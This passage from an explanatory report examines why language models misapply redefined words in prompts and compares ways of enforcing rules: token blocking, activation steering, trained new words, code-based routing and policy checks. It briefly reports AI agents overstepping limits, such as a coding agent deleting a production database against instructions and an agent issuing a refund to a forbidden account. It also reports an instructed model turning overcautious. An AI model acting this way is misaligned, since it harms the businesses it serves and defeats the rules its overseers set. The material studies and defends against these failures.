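Other studies suggest that a definition's wording can matter less than its drafter might expect. For *Reading Law with Linguistics*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues surveyed 988 people and asked some of them whether a definition of "firearm" covered kits of unassembled gun parts. When the definition mentioned only weapons able to fire, 65% said yes, compared with 73% when it also covered weapons designed to fire or easily converted to do so. Nobody answered without a definition, so the survey can't show how much the word's usual meaning influenced the answers. Mott and Solomon found that mock jurors were less likely to describe an act as done "knowingly" when they could choose "recklessly" instead,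 whether or not they had the legal definitions.

But people don't always rely on ordinary meaning. Across five studies in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) found that people regularly take phrases in law to have technical meanings. People and models may make these errors for different reasons, but because people make them too, a model's failure to apply a definition perfectly is not, by itself, evidence of a defect peculiar to machines.

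### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose a warehouse policy defines "fragile" as weighing more than 20 kilograms and requires a red sticker on fragile items. The model has to decide whether a 2-kilogram glass vase needs a sticker. It doesn't under the policy, but the usual meaning of "fragile" suggests that it does.

The answer key has to be settled first, which a program can do here by comparing each weight with 20. Several people should also answer the questions without seeing the key. The policy should say that "fragile" means *only* this, to avoid the problem with "dog means cat". The correct answer to half of the questions should be "yes", as it is for a solid iron anvil weighing 30 kilograms. Otherwise, any change that made the model say "no" more often would look like an improvement.

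The table shows what four of the explanations predict for a model that gets the vase wrong.

| Test | Prior outweighs the rule | Misreading | Failure to combine | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "fragile" with an invented word | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Little change | Fewer errors |
| Ask separately which paraphrase matches the policy | Right choice | Wrong choice | Right choice | Right choice |
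| Add that 2 is not more than 20 | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Repeat the definition | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Add that the unusual meaning is deliberate | No better than repeating it | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |

Testing with an invented word distinguishes failures to combine from the other three causes. In the paraphrase question, one wrong option should add the usual meaning to the stated one, for example "weighs more than 20 kilograms or breaks easily". For the last row, a sentence confirming that the meaning is deliberate also gives the definition more space in the prompt, so repeating the definition serves as a control.

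The experiment should also vary the strength of the prior separately from the oddness of the definition. "Thread" is strongly associated with sewing, but a programmer would find nothing odd about defining it as a process. If errors increase with the strength of the association, the prior is the more likely cause. If they increase with oddness among words with equally strong associations, doubt about the definition is more likely.

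An error can also have two causes, so that removing either one alone leaves the answer wrong. The experimenter should test the four changes to the prompt in every combination, which gives 16 versions of each question. If the vase error disappears only when the prompt both uses an invented word and states that 2 is not more than 20, the word misled the model and the model also failed to compare the numbers.

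## Ways to enforce a rule beyond stating it

If a model breaks a rule in its prompt, a developer can change the wording, block certain words, alter the model's internal activity, train the model further, or check its actions with ordinary code. Each method suits some of the causes described in the previous section better than others.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | Cause it addresses |
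|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the familiar word in the prompt | Nothing | Whatever useful information the familiar word carried | The prior outweighs the rule |
| Block words during generation | The blocked words never appear | Another wrong word may take their place | A habit of using particular words |
| Steer internal activity | Nothing | Switches of language, nonsense, and the need for access to the model's weights | The prior, if the developer finds the right signal |
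| Train the model | Nothing | Examples, computing time and access to the weights | Potentially any cause except a wrong answer key |
| Check or route in code | The coded conditions apply to every action the code intercepts | Programming, wrongly refused actions, and cases passed to people | Failure to combine the rule with the facts, and the prior where the facts come from records |

### Changing the wording

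*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls relying on prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement, because a prompt can guide a model but can't compel it. In one of its examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

If a word's usual meaning misleads the model, the developer can still easily remove that cause of error by using a word that has no usual meaning. In the program tests, most reasoning models made fewer errors with unfamiliar characters than with familiar symbols whose meanings had been swapped. But a familiar word often carries useful information. An invented word in place of "Trademarks", for example, would not indicate that the term covers names. A label such as "Exhibit A Names" might keep that information without suggesting that similar names count too.

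### Blocking words

The software that runs a model can block a word by setting the logits of its tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The remaining probabilities scale up in proportion:

P′(word) = P(word) / (1 − total probability of the blocked words)

Suppose the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model gives "hospital" a probability of 0.60, "clinic" 0.25 and "forest" 0.10. Blocking "hospital" raises "clinic" to 0.625 and "forest" to only 0.25, so the model still answers by the usual meaning. Blocking works best when the rule is itself a ban on certain words or characters, such as em dashes.

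In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without saying any of the related words listed on a card, and the others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two small open models write descriptions for 194 Italian cards. They either listed the forbidden words in the prompt or blocked them as the model wrote. One blocking method banned a fixed list of tokens from the start. The other checked each word after the model finished it and, if the word was forbidden, went back so the model could choose again. They also tried steering the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma.

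The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained no forbidden word, no word with the same root and no target word.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Rule in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Fixed list of blocked tokens | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Checking each finished word | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
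| Steering | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

Blocking words worked better than stating the rule in the prompt for two of the three setups, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning did better with the rule in the prompt. Nearly all the failures under blocking were descriptions that gave away the target word, which wasn't on the block list. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave it away in 17.5% of descriptions under blocking and 3.1% with the rule in the prompt. Blocking didn't cause much of that difference, since the model also gave the word away in 12.9% of descriptions with no rule at all. Adding the target word to the block list should remove most of these failures.

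A fixed list can also block far too much. One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, so the software blocked all 2,171 tokens that shared a beginning with *per* ("for") or *la* ("the"), including common words the description might need. Checking finished words avoids most of this, but takes extra computation whenever the model has to go back.

People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under blocking (24 of 63), 31% under steering (9 of 29) and 23% with the rule in the prompt (15 of 64). Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, whereas an instructed model becomes overcautious. The evidence for this is weak. The differences could be due to chance, and some descriptions written under blocking may have been easy to guess because they contained the answer. When people wrote descriptions without time pressure for a different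 set of cards, other people guessed 85% of the words.

### Steering internal activity

To steer Gemma, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that responded most strongly to it. While Gemma was writing, they then moved its activations away from the average direction of those features:

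new activation = *h* + α‖*h*‖*d*

Here *h* is the original activation, ‖*h*‖ is its length, *d* is the average direction, and a negative α moves the activation away from *d*.

Steering raised Gemma's compliance from 34.0% to 55.7% when the prompt had no list of forbidden words. The study doesn't show whether steering would add anything to a stated rule. Steering also had severe side effects. Among the descriptions that people read, Gemma switched out of Italian in 45% of those written under steering, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6% under blocking and none with the rule in the prompt. Some descriptions were fluent but made no sense. For the semolina card, Gemma described a hard, round bump on the skin under steering and a salty drop of liquid under blocking.

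A feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily cause the model to say it. Similarly, when Basu and colleagues changed medical-hazard features, this had no effect on which hazards the model detected. For redefined words, steering would also have to preserve support for the answer the definition requires. Some of the activation patches in the "small" and "big" experiments failed to do this.

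### Training a new word

Training can change how a model responds to every prompt, as priority training and reinforcement learning on bandit games do. But it may make a model harder to steer with other definitions, as Llama Guard's results on Bluesky's policy suggest.

*Neologism learning* adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Each training prompt contained a question and a request, using the new word, for a certain kind of answer. It was paired with a response that had the desired property. Training adjusted the embedding until such responses became more likely than the model's usual ones. Nothing else in the model changed, so prompts without the new word should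 produce the same answers as before.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven properties and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples the new word closed:

share closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, reducing answers to about two sentences. Words for short answers, flattery, refusals, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" closed 95% to 105% of their gaps, but the word for long answers closed only 36%. The average was 92%.

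A new word has no familiar meaning to compete with its trained one, so the method should address the first cause of error. However, none of these experiments tested the method against a conflicting learned meaning. On five other concepts, such as mentioning islands, the new words scored about 1.79 out of 2 on average and plain English descriptions scored 1.82, so stating the request worked just as well with much less effort. Across five of the original properties, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap for Gemma and 96% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

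When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word it had learned for one-sentence answers, the response included the claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and it listed "lack" as a synonym. They then asked the original Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer length from 37 sentences to 4, although few people would take "lack" to mean "brief".

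Each new word's embedding began as a copy of an ordinary word's, either "accurate" or "single", which may explain some of the odd descriptions. After training, Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms for the word that produced short answers, and "solitary", "lone" and "single" for the word that made it use "like". So the ordinary meanings may have partly survived training, even though the new words controlled the answers.

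Control weakened when the wording of the request changed. Words trained with a single phrasing closed 101% of the gap when the request used that phrasing, 75% when it was rephrased, and 52% when it combined two new words. Training on more phrasings raised the results to 96% for rephrased requests and 76% for combined words.

### Passing cases elsewhere

Code outside the model can make a decision instead of leaving it to the model. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compared this with only telling models about their weaknesses. The study covered 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which stronger models have since replaced. Each task had two parts that needed different skills, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. A skill counted as a weak area if the model scored below its own median on it in an earlier test. The table shows how often a model answered a part in a weak area without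 help and got it wrong.

| Condition | Wrong answers given without help |
|---|---|
| No information about weak areas | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Code uses the scores to decide what to pass on | 14.3% |

Seeing the scores made no difference, and the instruction helped a little. Routing by code cut these failures by 76%, or by about 56% if missing responses count as wrong.

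This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure ignores any part that the model passes on. Code that passed on everything would score zero. On average across 11 models, routing raised the share of parts passed on from 10.2% to 54.3%, but in 38.7% of the cases it passed on, the model would have answered correctly. Wrong answers given without help fell from 57.4% of all parts to 24.7%. Passing on the same number of parts at random would have reduced them to about 29%, so most of the improvement came from having the models answer less often.

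The benefit also depends on how often the people and tools that take over the cases are right. If they were always right, overall success would rise from 43% to 75%. In a check on 540 of these cases, they were right only 50.2% of the time, and at that rate success would rise from 37% to 47%.

### Checking a refund policy

Code can also check whether an action follows a rule before the action takes effect. Take an invented refund policy with four clauses.

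| Clause | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| The customer must return the item within 30 days of delivery | Code subtracts one date from the other |
| The refund can't exceed the price paid | Code compares two amounts |
| The money must go to the original payment method or a gift card | Code compares the destination with the order record |
| A late return needs a reasonable excuse | A person or a model judges the excuse |

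The code combines the four answers:

allow = (days ≤ 30 OR excuse accepted) AND refund ≤ price AND destination permitted

Suppose a customer received a parcel on 3 March and returned it on 9 April, 37 days later, after a stay in hospital. Code can determine that the return is late, but not whether the excuse is reasonable. But it can require a recorded decision about the excuse before any refund. Even if a model accepts an unreasonable excuse, the code can prevent it from refunding too much or sending the money to the wrong account.

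Code can enforce a clause if the relevant facts exist as reliable data, the answer can be calculated from them, and the software can stop the action. Making a policy more precise can let code enforce more of it. If "reasonable excuse" meant a hospital stay of at least three nights, code could count the nights once someone had read the dates from the hospital's letter. Code also has no learned association between vases and fragility, so it would apply the warehouse's odd definition of "fragile" as written. Whether an assistant is being tactful can't be calculated this way, so Baracaldo recommends model-based checks for rules of that kind and code wherever a rule is precise enough.

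In a test reported in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account that wasn't used to pay for the order. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule against this, which was in its system prompt. When code checked the order record, the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person. In a similar case in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who had paid by gift card wanted the refund on a Mastercard. The code stopped the refund and returned a correction, the agent explained the rule, and the customer accepted a refund to the gift card.

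### Mistakes in the code

Somebody has to translate the policy into code, and a model that does this can misread it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The model turned the instruction to authenticate customers before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the customer was authenticated. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules for faults like this.

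The remaining rules then checked every attempt by an agent to change a record. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of rules they had written by hand.

| Result | Airline, no check | Airline, with check | Shop, no check | Shop, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
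| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The check lowered the airline agent's violation rate without reducing the number of tasks it completed, even though the agent made only a third as many changes. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses that were missing from the extracted rules. One of them restricts where a refund can go, which code can check exactly if the clause is included.

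Enforcing an ambiguous rule in code also requires choosing one reading of it. Both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change, and it is debatable whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. If it can, the shop agent's violation rate without the check is 13.6% instead of 30.8%, and the check barely increases the number of tasks completed without a violation. Yu and colleagues chose the stricter reading, which the code then applied every time.

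Overly strict code blocks legitimate actions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a model write Python checks for an airline policy, along with yes-or-no questions for the parts that need judgement. The first version of the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct actions. The model then saw examples of flagged actions and revised the code once, which lowered the rate to 1.4%. Testing code on past cases is therefore worth the effort, and each correction applies to every later case.

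### When code is worth the effort

A short list of rules may not need these methods. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) compared two systems. In one, a reasoning model applied rules from its prompt, and in the other, a model read the answers and a rule engine made the decision. The model alone decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly in conversations of up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. The combined system made no errors in 770 runs. The conversations were artificial and most measurements used one family of models, so 64 questions is not a general threshold. But the pattern fits the earlier program tests, where small error rates added up over many steps.

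On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per run, compared with 0.72 cents for the combined system. A badly chosen check can also make a weak model worse. Handschuh and colleagues required one small model to quote the document exactly for every value it extracted. Its accuracy fell from 60% when it worked alone to 45%, because the code rejected correct values with imperfect quotations.
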